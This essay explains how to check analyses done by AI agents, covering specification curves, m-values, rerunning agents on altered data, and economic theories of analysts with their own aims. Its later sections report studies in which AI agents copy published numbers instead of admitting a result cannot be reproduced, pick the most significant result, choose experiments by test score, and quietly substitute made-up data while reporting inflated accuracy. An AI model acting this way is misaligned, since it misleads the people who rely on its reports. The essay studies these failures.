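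The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. This time the estimates converged, with the spread falling by 80 to 99 percent among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. On market efficiency, 71 percent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratios in the top reports. But on volume, 87 percent of those measuring in dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those measuring in shares switched to dollars. With the first round's split of 90 agents using dollars and 60 using shares, these rates would leave about 52 using dollars and 98 using shares. The reports' arguments can't easily explain switches in both directions, since the same reports can't have shown both that shares are better and that dollars are.

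Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents mostly imitated what they saw. They tested only one round of review with simple prompts, so a better review procedure might do more. Their result is still a warning for companies that keep a library of example reports for their AI analysts to follow, because the analyses will start to agree and a manager may take that agreement as evidence.

Review did better at finding plain errors. Gao and Xiao later had agents reanalyse ten published papers, and a separate agent checked the code. It found five problems that made the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and the numbers it produced would have looked plausible.

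### Checkers who know what they should find

A person who asks an AI to check an analysis usually includes the result. Tucker and colleagues used SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers, to test whether this is a problem. They gave AI agents each paper's data and code and asked them to reproduce particular results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent. Much of Codex's shortfall came from code it couldn't get to run.

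In ten of the tasks, data or code was missing, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the files. The researchers then added the published paper, and in a further test also told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and choose results close to the published ones. These are the shares of correct answers on the ten impossible tasks, over three runs:

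| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| With the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| With the paper and the instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

When the agents went wrong, they substituted numbers from the paper. The researchers attribute the drop to the instruction, but only Codex did noticeably worse with it. For Claude Code, the paper alone accounted for the drop, and the instruction made no clear difference. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only ten tasks.

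On the full set of tasks, both changes seemed to help. Giving Codex the paper raised its accuracy from 62.1 to 65.4 percent, and adding the instruction raised it to 74.1 percent, mainly because Codex gave up less often. The extra information therefore makes the checker look more capable, but it also makes the checker less likely to report that a check is impossible. A manager who wants her 4.1 percent confirmed should give the checking agent the data and the code without the number, then compare its result with hers.

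### Which questions each control answers

The controls differ in which of the reader's four questions they can help with:

| | Does the number follow from the code? | Does the code match the account? | Is the method defensible? | Would the analyst have chosen it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | yes | no | no | no |
| Advance plan | no | only if someone compares them | only if someone reviews the plan | yes, for the choices it fixes, if nobody had seen results |
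| Masked outcomes | no | no | no | yes, for choices made under the mask |
| Held-back data | no | no | no | no, but a lucky choice will usually fail the test |
| Review of a summary | no | no | partly, since reviewers disagree | no |
| Audit of the full session | yes | yes | partly | only if the search is in the session |

Only the plan and the mask can directly establish whether the analyst would have made the same choices with different data, and both have to be in place before anyone sees a result. The shop manager already has her report, so it is too late for either. She can still have the code rerun and the session audited, and if both go well, she will know that the analysis is competent. To find out whether the analyst's choices depended on her sales figures, someone would have to run it again on different ones.

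## Rerunning the analysis to see how selective a result is

The shop manager has one estimate, −4.1 percent, from one specification. One way to find out how much it depends on the analyst's choices is to run many other specifications on the same sales file and see whether −4.1 percent is typical or unusual. Another is to give the same AI analyst altered versions of the file and see whether it still chooses the same specification, which shows whether the result influenced the choice. Running many specifications used to take more work than most researchers could manage. The second test was hardly possible with human analysts, because they remember what they did last time.

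### All the specifications instead of one

A multiverse analysis runs all or many defensible specifications and reports all the results. The table that Herndon and colleagues made from Reinhart and Rogoff's debt data comes close to one, because it shows that getting the very low growth figure requires both the year exclusions and the country weights.

For larger sets of estimates, researchers draw a specification curve. They sort the estimates from lowest to highest, plot them with their confidence intervals, and mark below each one which options produced it. If all the estimates at one end of the manager's curve came from measuring sales in revenue, the marks would make that easy to see.

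Counting the significant estimates doesn't test the curve as a whole, because the estimates share the same data. To test it, an analyst can pretend that the price rose in other regions or on other dates, rebuild the curve each time, and count how often it is at least as one-sided as the real one.

Gao and Xiao explain that the inventors of the specification curve wanted each specification to fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. Researchers had to draw up the list of specifications by hand, and Miao and colleagues point out that the curve covered only the alternatives one analyst had thought of.

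### The m-value

Miao and colleagues use agents to collect the specifications and then measure how unusual a reported result is among them. Let t₀ be the reported result and T the result of a specification drawn at random from the defensible ones. The m-value is

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

If 12 of 1,000 specifications give a fall in sales of 4.1 percent or more, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.012, and m is twice that, 0.024. The doubling allows for results just as unusual in the other direction, as in a two-sided p-value. Unlike a p-value, which compares a result with what the same analysis would give on other data, an m-value compares it with the results of other analyses of the same data.

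The set of specifications comes from a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 60 agents, giving 20 a pro-immigration persona, 20 an anti-immigration persona and 20 a neutral one. They mixed personas because an agent's stated belief affects which specifications it tries. Each agent logged 100 specifications, for a total of about 6,000. An AI review then removed those with serious errors, leaving 4,392. The set cost about $100 to produce and can be reused for any reported result on the same question and data.

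The middle 95 percent of these specifications had Z statistics from −5.3 to +2.9, so the same survey can yield either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect sizes, this range is 0.040 wide, about 2.8 times as wide as the 95 percent confidence interval a reader would normally see from a single analysis, which is 0.014 wide on average.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If these specifications were typical of the agents' set, 5 percent would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40 percent for the human teams and 16.7 percent for the agents. The researchers take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

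That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Human results may fall in the tails simply because people analyse data differently from agents, and about 20 percent of the human specifications used a type of model that no agent had used. The 897 specifications also came from only 42 teams, so one team with unusual habits can contribute many extreme results. Rebuilding the set with Codex agents changed little, as 93 percent of the human results stayed on the same side of m = 0.05. The finding is therefore less likely to depend on one company's model, but it could still depend on something agents have in common.

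Gunsilius and colleagues object that an m-value depends on which agents one includes in the comparison. Suppose someone adds 500 specifications from agents even more convinced that the price rise hurt sales, and 60 of those specifications reach −4.1 percent. Now 72 of 1,500 specifications do, and m rises from 0.024 to 0.096, although neither the data nor the reported analysis has changed. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and ask researchers to report the personas, prompts and models they used. Personas may also be less useful now for widening the search, because they seemed to have no effect on the newer models that Gunsilius and colleagues tested.

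An m-value also doesn't measure whether an effect exists. If all 1,000 specifications show a fall in sales of between 3 and 9 percent, a report of a 3 percent fall gets a tiny m-value, even though sales fell in every analysis.

### Ten published papers

Gao and Xiao use a planned list instead of whatever specifications a group of agents happens to try. They applied it to ten studies from a leading management journal, whose authors had made their data and code available. Separate agents did the work in this order:

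1. Reproduce the published estimates. Nothing else starts until the numbers match.
2. List the analytic choices, such as which records to keep, how to define the outcome and which estimator to use. This gave between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. Rate every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and fix the method for calculating p-values. This happens before anyone has run an alternative, so nobody can drop an option because of its result.
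4. Write a script that runs the combinations of the most important options.
5. Check the script against the list and the data, and send it back if it contains a serious error.

Of the 1,857 options for all ten papers, the rating agents rejected 281 as invalid and marked 624 as questionable. The published conclusion survives in a specification if the estimate has the published sign and p is below 0.05. Two papers had two parts each, which the table shows separately:

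| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Conclusion survives | An important issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | how to define the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | which units count as separate evidence |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | which units count as separate evidence |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% | few treated units |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% | data only for a selected group |
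| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | comparing with units already treated |
| F, main evidence | 96 | 100% | 67% | how the treatment enters the model |
| F, further evidence | 74 | 68% | 20% | how the treatment enters the model |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | how to clean the sample |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | how to calculate the p-value |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | a trend that began earlier |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | an apparent effect before the treatment |

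The effect usually kept its direction in the reruns but often lost statistical significance. Paper C calculated its standard error as if smaller units were independent, although a whole area received the treatment at once. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15. The estimates from the reruns were typically about 1.2 times the published one, so the correction weakened the evidence without suggesting a smaller effect.

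A multiverse can add information even when a result is fairly solid. Paper A studied a policy that took effect on a single date, and all 216 specifications gave a positive effect. Gao and Xiao moved the date to 172 other points in time and rebuilt the specification curve for each, which gave a p-value of 0.035 for the curve as a whole. An earlier set of dates, some too close to the real one, had given a p-value of about 0.1. The typical effect was about half the published one without control variables that the policy might itself have changed.

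The survival column makes some papers look worse than they are, because it counts p = 0.049 as support and p = 0.051 as failure. Paper G has a survival rate of 17 percent, or one specification out of six. Its published construction had p = 0.033 under the chosen test. The other five specifications, which cleaned the sample differently, gave values from 0.051 to 0.098, so the evidence became weaker but didn't disappear.

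The papers discussed many of the choices that mattered most only briefly or not at all. Five papers also explicitly claimed that their results were robust when their own data did not support this. One stated that its results were the same when the standard errors accounted for the level at which the treatment was assigned, but every headline specification lost its significance under that adjustment. When authors had identified and explained an important choice, the assessment often supported them.

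These percentages don't show how much of the journal is fragile, because the archive holds more than 400 sets of data and code, and only five of the ten papers came from a random draw. Gao and Xiao also withhold the papers' identities to protect their authors, so outsiders can't compare the verdicts with the papers.

An assessment cost between $28 and $96 per paper, with a median of $56, and took two to five hours of agent time. At that price a journal could assess every empirical paper it accepts, though someone who knows the subject would still have to judge the disputed choices.

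### Who decides what belongs on the list

Gao and Xiao had a second company's model repeat all ten assessments, and it reached the same overall verdict on six papers. In paper I, the treated and comparison groups had been drifting apart before the treatment, by almost as much as the published effect. The original assessment controlled for this drift in every specification and found 10 percent survival. The second model never proposed that control and found 46 percent.

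The two assessments of paper H calculated p-values differently. The treatment had been assigned at random, so the first assessment redrew the assignment many times and counted how often chance gave an estimate as large as the real one. None of the 180 specifications passed. The second assessment used a bootstrap, which generates artificial samples from the fitted model, and 38 percent passed. Redrawing the assignment also exposed a problem with the published specification, which produced an average estimate about four fifths as large as the reported one even with no treatment effect built in.

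Another approach starts with code that analysts have already written. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used 204 AI analyses from Bertran and colleagues' red-card experiment and 19 scripts from the original human teams. Language models marked the lines in each script that contained a decision and grouped decisions that did the same thing under different names. They then put two options under the same choice if one competent analyst could not use both in one script. For example, dropping players without a skin-tone rating and filling in the missing ratings are options for the same choice. Adjusting for league belongs to a different choice, because an analyst could both drop those players and adjust for league.

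The 223 scripts contained 3,946 decisions, which reduced to 777 options for 317 choices. Seventeen of these choices required a decision in at least a quarter of the analyses and really divided them. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the same AI analyses using a list of categories fixed in advance, and about a third of the decisions they extracted fitted none of the categories. Balaji and colleagues found that 60 percent of the most common choices had no counterpart in the fixed list. The scripts also contained choices that few people would think to list, such as switching off all warning messages.

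When the models had only the written reports, they recovered about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53 percent of those in the human analysts' code. So a multiverse analysis based on papers' methods sections would start from an incomplete list of decisions.

The figure of 317 is approximate, because repeating the grouping on identical input gave figures from 281 to 317. The common choices were much more stable. In two complete runs, all 40 choices that more than ten analyses had reached came out the same. The exercise cost $804 and so far covers only one dataset.

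Even this method can't find an alternative that nobody used. If every agent fits a trend line, as Gao and Xiao's Claude agents did, their scripts contain no alternative to it. Including scripts written by people and by models from several companies helps fill such gaps. In the ten-paper assessment, every omission that Gao and Xiao noticed made the published conclusion look more robust than it was. An agent could equally omit options that support a conclusion, which would make the conclusion's survival rate too low.

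Adding options can distort a multiverse too. Suppose the manager's list has two measures of sales, and the specifications with units all show a fall while those with revenue show none, so the verdict "sales fell" survives in half of them. If the agent splits revenue into revenue before refunds, after refunds and without tax, the survival rate drops to a quarter, although only the level of detail in the list has changed. Units and revenue also relate to different questions, as do the measures in the immigration set, so a separate curve for each would be better.

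### When the unusual specification is right

A multiverse analysis gives every specification equal weight, even though the most common method may be wrong. In the earlier invented example of regulars and new customers, ignoring customer type gave an effect of +2.6 units, while comparing like with like gave the correct effect of −1. If only 20 of 1,000 specifications make the correct comparison and all the others give +2.6, the correct result has an m-value of 0.04. A reader who treats a small m-value as a sign of manipulation would then suspect an analyst who reported the correct result.

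Screening out invalid options reduces this problem. If Gao and Xiao had kept paper C's method of calculating standard errors as one option, the survival rate would have averaged a valid test with an invalid one. But someone has to decide which options are invalid, so screening moves the disagreement to an earlier stage. Miao and colleagues' reviewer removed analyses with serious errors and kept the rest, so a barely acceptable specification counts as much as an excellent one.

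Paper J shows that screening can miss a flaw common to most of the grid. Its conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications, one of the better results in the table. Gao and Xiao then checked for an apparent effect before the treatment happened, when there could be none. Ninety of those 91 specifications failed this test. A different design, which compared each unit with itself over time, did well on the test and estimated an effect close to zero.

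The curve is therefore more useful for showing which choices need debate than for counting how many estimates fall on each side. If the manager learns that every negative estimate compares March with February and every positive one compares it with the previous March, she can ask which comparison suits her shop. Knowing, for example, that customers had rushed to buy in February would help her decide more than running another thousand specifications.

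### Running the analyst again on altered data

A multiverse shows what an analyst could have found, but not why it chose the specification it reported. Gunsilius and colleagues tested that choice. They first measured how badly agents can mislead when someone wants a striking result. They simulated a trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, in which the programme had no effect on any outcome. They then asked the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding".

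Claude Opus 5.5 reported a result with p ≤ 0.05 in 54 percent of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent. Eighteen independent tests, one per measurement, would produce at least one false alarm in about 60 percent of datasets (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The agents with higher rates must have looked beyond the 18 obvious tests, for instance at subgroups and other sets of controls. The request invited such searching, so these rates don't apply to an ordinary neutral question.

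The method corrects the p-value for the agent's tendency to choose an analysis when it looks good. Imagine 10,000 sales files like the manager's, all from a world in which the price rise had no effect. Her analyst's specification would give p ≤ 0.03 in 300 of them and a larger p-value in the other 9,700. Now suppose the agent chooses this specification in 60 percent of the favourable files and in 25 percent of the rest. It then reports the specification 180 times with p ≤ 0.03 and 2,425 times with a larger p-value. Among the files where it makes this choice, the share with p ≤ 0.03 is

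180 / (180 + 2,425) ≈ 0.069.

This is the corrected p-value. In general, let u be the reported p-value, a₁ the probability that the agent chooses the analysis on files where its p-value is u or less, and a₀ the probability that it does so on the other files. The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If the p-value has no influence on the choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the corrected p-value is u. If the agent reports the analysis only when it looks good, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1, so the report is no evidence. The selection multiplier is the ratio of the corrected to the reported p-value, here 0.069 / 0.03 ≈ 2.3, so the agent is 2.3 times as likely to choose the analysis when its p-value is this small as it is overall.

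Nobody has 10,000 files, so Gunsilius and colleagues estimate a₁ and a₀ from parts of the one they have:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without repeating any record.
2. Run the original code on each and sort them by whether the p-value is above or below the reported one.
3. Reset the agent and give it a subsample with the original instructions. Repeat this for many subsamples of both kinds.
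4. After each run, ask the agent which model and hypothesis it used, show it the original description and ask whether the two match.
5. Put the two matching rates into the formula.

The altered files have to look genuine. In early trials, agents noticed that the number of records did not match the data description and spent time trying to explain the difference, so the researchers changed the description as well. Related records must also stay together. For the shop, this would mean drawing whole regions, because it set its prices by region.

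In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in about 10 percent of the favourable subsamples and 0.3 percent of the others. The correction cut the model's rate of significant findings from 98 to 5.1 percent, about what a valid test should give. The rate fell from 97 to 5.9 percent on data from three published economics studies with an invented or reshuffled treatment.

This protection makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect 79 percent of the time and the corrected test 49 percent. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99 and 88 percent. A plan written before the analysis is therefore still better, when one is still possible.

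### What the correction finds in real data

In one test, GPT-6-Luna had to write a brief on immigration and welfare for a pro-immigration think tank, leading with the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six survey questions and chose the one about unemployment because it had the clearest negative estimate. In its log, it called the other five regressions a "breadth check". The multiplier was 2.4, and the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030. The result remained significant, so an agent can choose an analysis for its result and still report something the data support.

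The same finding had an m-value of 0.23, so it was unremarkable among 811 specifications from other agents. An agent can pick a result for its low p-value even when many other analyses would have given something similar.

Gunsilius and colleagues also used data on fast-food restaurants from a well-known study of minimum wages. Here GPT-6-Luna had a multiplier of 1.7, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 and did not lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks. Sonnet recognised the study in 19 percent of its runs, but disguising the data made hardly any difference. The same model reported significant results in 74 percent of the simulated datasets without effects, so a model's good behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

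An agent could instead multiply its p-value by the number of tests it ran, but that number can vary widely between runs. GPT-6.1-Sol did something similar on the restaurant data, counting 26 specifications and raising its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The rerun method gave 0.053. Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 across runs on parts of the same data, so the size of its correction depended heavily on how long it happened to search. The count also leaves out analyses the agent would have tried if the data had been different, an objection Gelman and Loken raised for human researchers.

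### What the correction takes on trust

Gunsilius and colleagues call one of their assumptions "trust your agent". It requires the code to calculate the right p-value, and the agent to describe its analysis accurately and recognise correctly whether two analyses match. If the code misses refunds marked "REFUNDED", every rerun of that code will miss them too, and the correction will be applied to a wrong number.

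If the agent overlooks a fifth of the true matches in both groups, a₁ and a₀ shrink by the same factor and the corrected p-value stays the same. False matches are worse because they make the two rates more alike. If the agent in the example wrongly declares a match in 10 percent of the runs that chose something else, the rates become 64 and 32.5 percent, and the corrected p-value drops from 0.069 to 0.057. For the restaurant data, the researchers had a stronger model check the matches.

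The agent must also select in much the same way on a small file as on the full one. The simulations used subsamples of 200 people out of 2,000, and an agent may search differently with so few. The agent also has to choose its original analysis often enough for the method to give an estimate. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets with an open request, the agent never chose its original analysis again in 640 reruns, so there was no estimate.

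Those reruns are the main expense. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per agent. At that price, 240 reruns would cost about $400, and 3,000, the number used for the restaurant data, would cost about $5,000. These are rough estimates, because prices differ between models and tasks. Either amount is a lot to pay to check a report that took a few minutes, unless an expensive decision depends on it.

The method covers only what the agent does after it receives its instructions. If the manager keeps starting new sessions until she likes the answer, the reruns don't account for her selection. They also don't detect a preference that stays the same whatever the data show. An analyst that always counts units has a multiplier of 1, so the correction leaves its p-value unchanged, even if it counts units because that measure is most likely to make the price rise look bad.

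## What an analyst with its own aim could do within defensible choices

An AI analyst that always counts units may have picked up the habit in training, or it may want the price rise to look bad. The shop manager gets the same report either way. Apart from plain mistakes and an unlucky sample of customers, her answer can be wrong for three reasons:

- random variation between runs, as when one copy of the model drops the wholesale buyers and the next keeps them;
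- a consistent lean that nobody intended, like the Codex agents' habit of counting shares in the trading study;
- deliberate steering by an analyst that prefers one outcome.

Averaging many runs helps only with the random variation. Suppose the price rise really reduced sales by 2 percent. A lean takes one percentage point off every estimate, steering takes off another, and the random part has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The typical error of an average of n runs is then

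√((1 + 1)² + 1.9²/n).

| Runs averaged | Random part | Lean | Steering | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

After 100 runs the average stays close to −4 percent, so the manager would be very sure of a number twice the size of the true one.

These averages don't show how much of the error is lean and how much is steering. Someone could test this by swapping the labels in the file, so that the regions with the price rise appear as the regions without it. An analyst that counts units out of habit would still count units, and its estimate would change sign. An analyst that wants bad news about the price would now see units going up and have a reason to try another measure. But an honest analyst that expects higher prices to reduce sales might also distrust the increase in units and look further. The swap can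 therefore show that an analyst treats welcome and unwelcome results differently, but not why.

Intent is hard to establish for people too, because a researcher who sincerely believes a hypothesis can analyse data in the same way as one who only wants a headline. Thomas and colleagues recall Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, whose findings on eating habits had shaped public policy. Investigators found that the lab had often sliced and reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted 18 papers, and the lab's director, Brian Wansink, resigned.

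Economists who study delegation assume that the analyst has a preference, then ask which rules would still produce a useful answer.

### Freedom that cannot tilt the result

Spiess (2017), in *Optimal Estimation when Researcher and Social Preferences are Misaligned*, imagines a designer, such as a journal or a drug regulator, who wants an accurate estimate from a randomised experiment. The investigator who analyses the data knows more about the subject than the designer but may want a large effect, for instance to get published. The designer can't observe what she knows or wants, and can only restrict her methods. The investigator's remaining choice is how to adjust for characteristics such as age or earlier earnings. A good adjustment makes the estimate more precise, but searching through many adjustments can bias it.

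Spiess's answer is to fix the bias in advance, for example at zero, and leave the rest to the investigator. A method is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true effect over all the ways the random assignment could have turned out. Write τ for the true effect, τ̂ for the estimate and t for the number the investigator would like to report. For any unbiased method,

E(τ̂ − t)² = E(τ̂ − τ)² + E(τ − t)².

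The last term doesn't depend on the method, so the investigator can get closer to her preferred number, on average, only by getting closer to the truth.

Spiess illustrates this with a worker who would earn $1,190 after a training programme and $1,080 without it, so the effect is $110. A coin toss decides whether he gets the training, and nobody sees both figures. A crude unbiased method estimates the effect as twice his earnings if he was trained and minus twice his earnings if he wasn't. The two possible estimates, +$2,380 and −$2,160, average $110, but the standard error is $2,270. The investigator can get a more precise estimate by guessing the worker's earnings from his characteristics and from data on other workers, and subtracting the guess before doubling. If she guesses $1,100, the possible estimates are +$180 and +$40, which still average $110, and the standard error falls to $70.

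Now suppose she wants the programme to look good and enters a guess of $500. The possible results become +$1,380 and −$1,160, which again average $110. Her false guess makes the estimate much noisier but doesn't change its average. The average stays the same only if she guesses without knowing the worker's earnings or whether he got the training. Otherwise she could inflate the estimate by guessing low for trained workers and high for the others.

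An investigator can prove that she kept to this rule by registering an algorithm that makes the guesses. She can also divide the data among several researchers. Each searches their own part freely and returns a formula for predicting earnings in the rest. Spiess shows that, under fairly general conditions, two such researchers are enough to approach the best possible precision in large samples. Separate AI agents could do this for little money, with a fixed program to combine their predictions.

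The result depends on what the investigator wants. Spiess assumes that she wants her estimate to be close to some target, and says the rule also works if she wants a small standard error or a low p-value, as long as the inference is valid. But if she gains only when the estimate passes a high threshold, she may prefer a noisier estimate. When the true effect is zero, an unbiased estimate shows a fall of at least 4 percent about 2 percent of the time if its standard error is 1.9, and about 16 percent of the time if its standard error is 4.

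A more serious limit for the shop is that Spiess assumes random assignment and a fixed question. The manager's company chose which regions got the price rise, so no adjustment is guaranteed to be unbiased. The rule also doesn't cover the choice between measuring units and revenue, and an analyst with an aim would probably start there.

### Choosing a model after seeing the facts

Outside randomised experiments, the analyst has to rely more on a model, and a model is usually only an approximation. Economists often fit such models by picking a few features of the data, called moments, that the model has to reproduce. Suppose the manager's analyst uses a model in which a price rise changes sales by b percent in the first month and by twice as much in the second. Sales actually fell by 2 percent in March and by 6 percent in April, so no value of b fits both months. The estimate depends on what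 the analyst asks the model to match:

| Feature to match | Equation | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
| March | b = −2 | −2 |
| April | 2b = −6 | −3 |
| Sum of both months | 3b = −8 | −2.7 |
| April minus March | b = −4 | −4 |
| April minus three times March | −b = 0 | 0 |

Few people would accept the bottom row, but an analyst could justify each of the other rows in a sentence. Data on more customers would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes from the model rather than from chance.

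*The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) shows that this is a general problem. A researcher can make any value of the parameter the only solution by choosing the moments, often with little increase in the reported standard error. Its example is an economic model of firms that pay a cost whenever they change their prices. The paper suggests restricting the choice of moments, requiring reasons for it, or having researchers commit to it beforehand. Requiring reasons is probably the weakest of these remedies against an AI analyst, which can write a plausible justification for almost any choice in seconds.

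A misleading model may fit the data better than the true one, so a reader can't rely on poor fit to detect it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) explains why, using a theory in which a persuader and a receiver both know the data and the persuader can only propose a way to interpret them. The receiver adopts whichever model makes the data more likely.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed, and at first considers every success rate equally likely. The true success rate is the same for every company, so the correct prediction is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57 percent. A persuader says that something changed after the second failure and that only the last three companies count, which raises the prediction to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent. The investor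 prefers this false model because it makes the entrepreneur's exact history five times as likely as the true model does, at 8.3 percent compared with 1.7 percent.

That comparison doesn't account for the persuader choosing the turning point after seeing the history. The change could have come after any of the first four companies, and the average fit of those four models is 3.8 percent. An investor who used this average would find the idea of a change 2.3 times as convincing as the true model, instead of five times. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers don't make this correction and can't think of other models themselves. In an extension, they let receivers be more sceptical of biased experts, and the main results are similar.

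The need to fit the data limits the persuader. If the receiver gives a claim a prior probability p, and the data have a probability f under his own model, then no acceptable model can raise his belief in the claim above p/f. For instance, suppose an investor thinks that 20 percent of funds are good, and he sees a fund with high past returns, which have a probability of 35 percent under his own model. That model puts the chance that this fund is good at 43 percent, and a broker can raise it to at most 0.20 / 0.35, or 57 percent. The broker cannot convince him that high returns prove a fund is good, because high returns would then have a probability of at most 20 percent, and the investor's own model would fit the data better.

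The persuader has more room when f is small, which is usual with long and noisy records. More data can help the persuader, because a longer history has more points at which to claim that something changed. Hearing from someone who knows the truth may not protect the receiver, because the true model of random data often fits poorly. Competition between persuaders favours models that fit the past so well that nothing in the data seems surprising, so the receiver learns little from the data.

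A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a model that an AI analyst chose after seeing the shop's sales figures. If the analyst says customers began behaving differently in mid-January and drops all earlier data, the manager should ask how many other dates it could have chosen. It would be better to agree on the comparison period before the analyst sees any sales figures.

### Reporting only the best results

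An analyst can also keep the model unchanged and select which observations to report. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) studies a researcher who privately sees k observations and must report exactly n of them. The researcher wants the evaluator to think well of a treatment and so reports the n highest. The evaluator knows this and allows for it. Whether the evaluator learns less from these than from n random observations depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

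When n = 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten observations is 1.54 above the truth on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. An evaluator who knows there were ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more accurate estimate than one random observation would give. With exponential noise, which produces very high values more often, the highest observation has a standard deviation of about 1.24, compared with 1 for a random observation, so selection makes the estimate less accurate. Seeing all ten observations would be better than seeing a selected or a random one, because their average has a standard deviation of 0.32.

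The favourable result holds only if the evaluator knows how many observations the researcher could choose from. Suppose the evaluator corrects for ten observations when the researcher had 100. The highest of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the truth, so the corrected figure is still almost one standard deviation too high. The manager has this problem with an AI analyst, because she doesn't know whether it tried ten specifications or a thousand. The exact figures don't apply to her case, because specifications that use the same customers are not independent observations.

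People may not properly correct for a researcher's selection, even in a simple setting. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on an earlier version of this theory. Participants who played the researcher selected much as the theory predicts, but those who played the evaluator deviated from it significantly. In theory, the chance to manipulate sometimes hurts the researcher because the evaluator sees through it, but in the experiment the researcher always gained.

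If the researcher may report any number of observations, the theory predicts that she will report all of them, because the evaluator assumes the worst about anything missing. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that the evaluator then has to read everything, and may prefer to ask for a small selection under some kinds of noise. AI reduces this work, since a second agent can read a thousand results. It therefore seems more sensible to require an AI analyst to report all its results than to rely on readers to correct for selection, though someone still has to check that the set is complete.

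### What AI systems do without being asked

These theories assume that the analyst has a stake in the result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether AI systems favour good-looking results when nobody asks them to. It studied two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write the paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes.

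Machine-learning researchers usually train a program on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part, called the validation set, and hold back a third part for one final test. In both AI systems, the component that scores finished experiments and selects which one to continue with or report had access to the test scores.

Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked the same way on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score and the other way round. Each system chose 200 times from the original sets and 200 times from the altered ones:

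| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time, apparently because that experiment had a high test score. A component that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions. Choosing results by their test scores is selective reporting after the fact, and no user had requested it.

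The reversal exaggerates the conflict a system would normally face. If five equally good programs each get about 75 percent right on a test of 10,000 items, picking the highest score overstates the chosen program's accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. On a test of 100 items, the overstatement could reach five points. It also depends on how many experiments the system runs before it chooses.

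Luo and colleagues gave two AI systems a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty, in random order, and asked each to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the five difficulty levels when it wasn't shown earlier results, with 18 percent of its choices coming from the easiest level. That share rose to 47 percent when it was shown the best previous score on each dataset. The systems also had to choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which gave worse scores because of errors planted in the data. Neither system consistently chose the one with better scores, and Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the instructions listed them.

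Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and the finished paper did not always mention it. The researchers had not set out to test for this behaviour, but it was the most worrying one for a reader. In three of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy on a task where wrong labels limited an honest score to about 70 or 80 percent. In its logs, Agent Laboratory explained one such substitution as a way to speed up training or prototyping. That sounds more like a shortcut than a plan to deceive, but an undisclosed substitution still misleads the reader.

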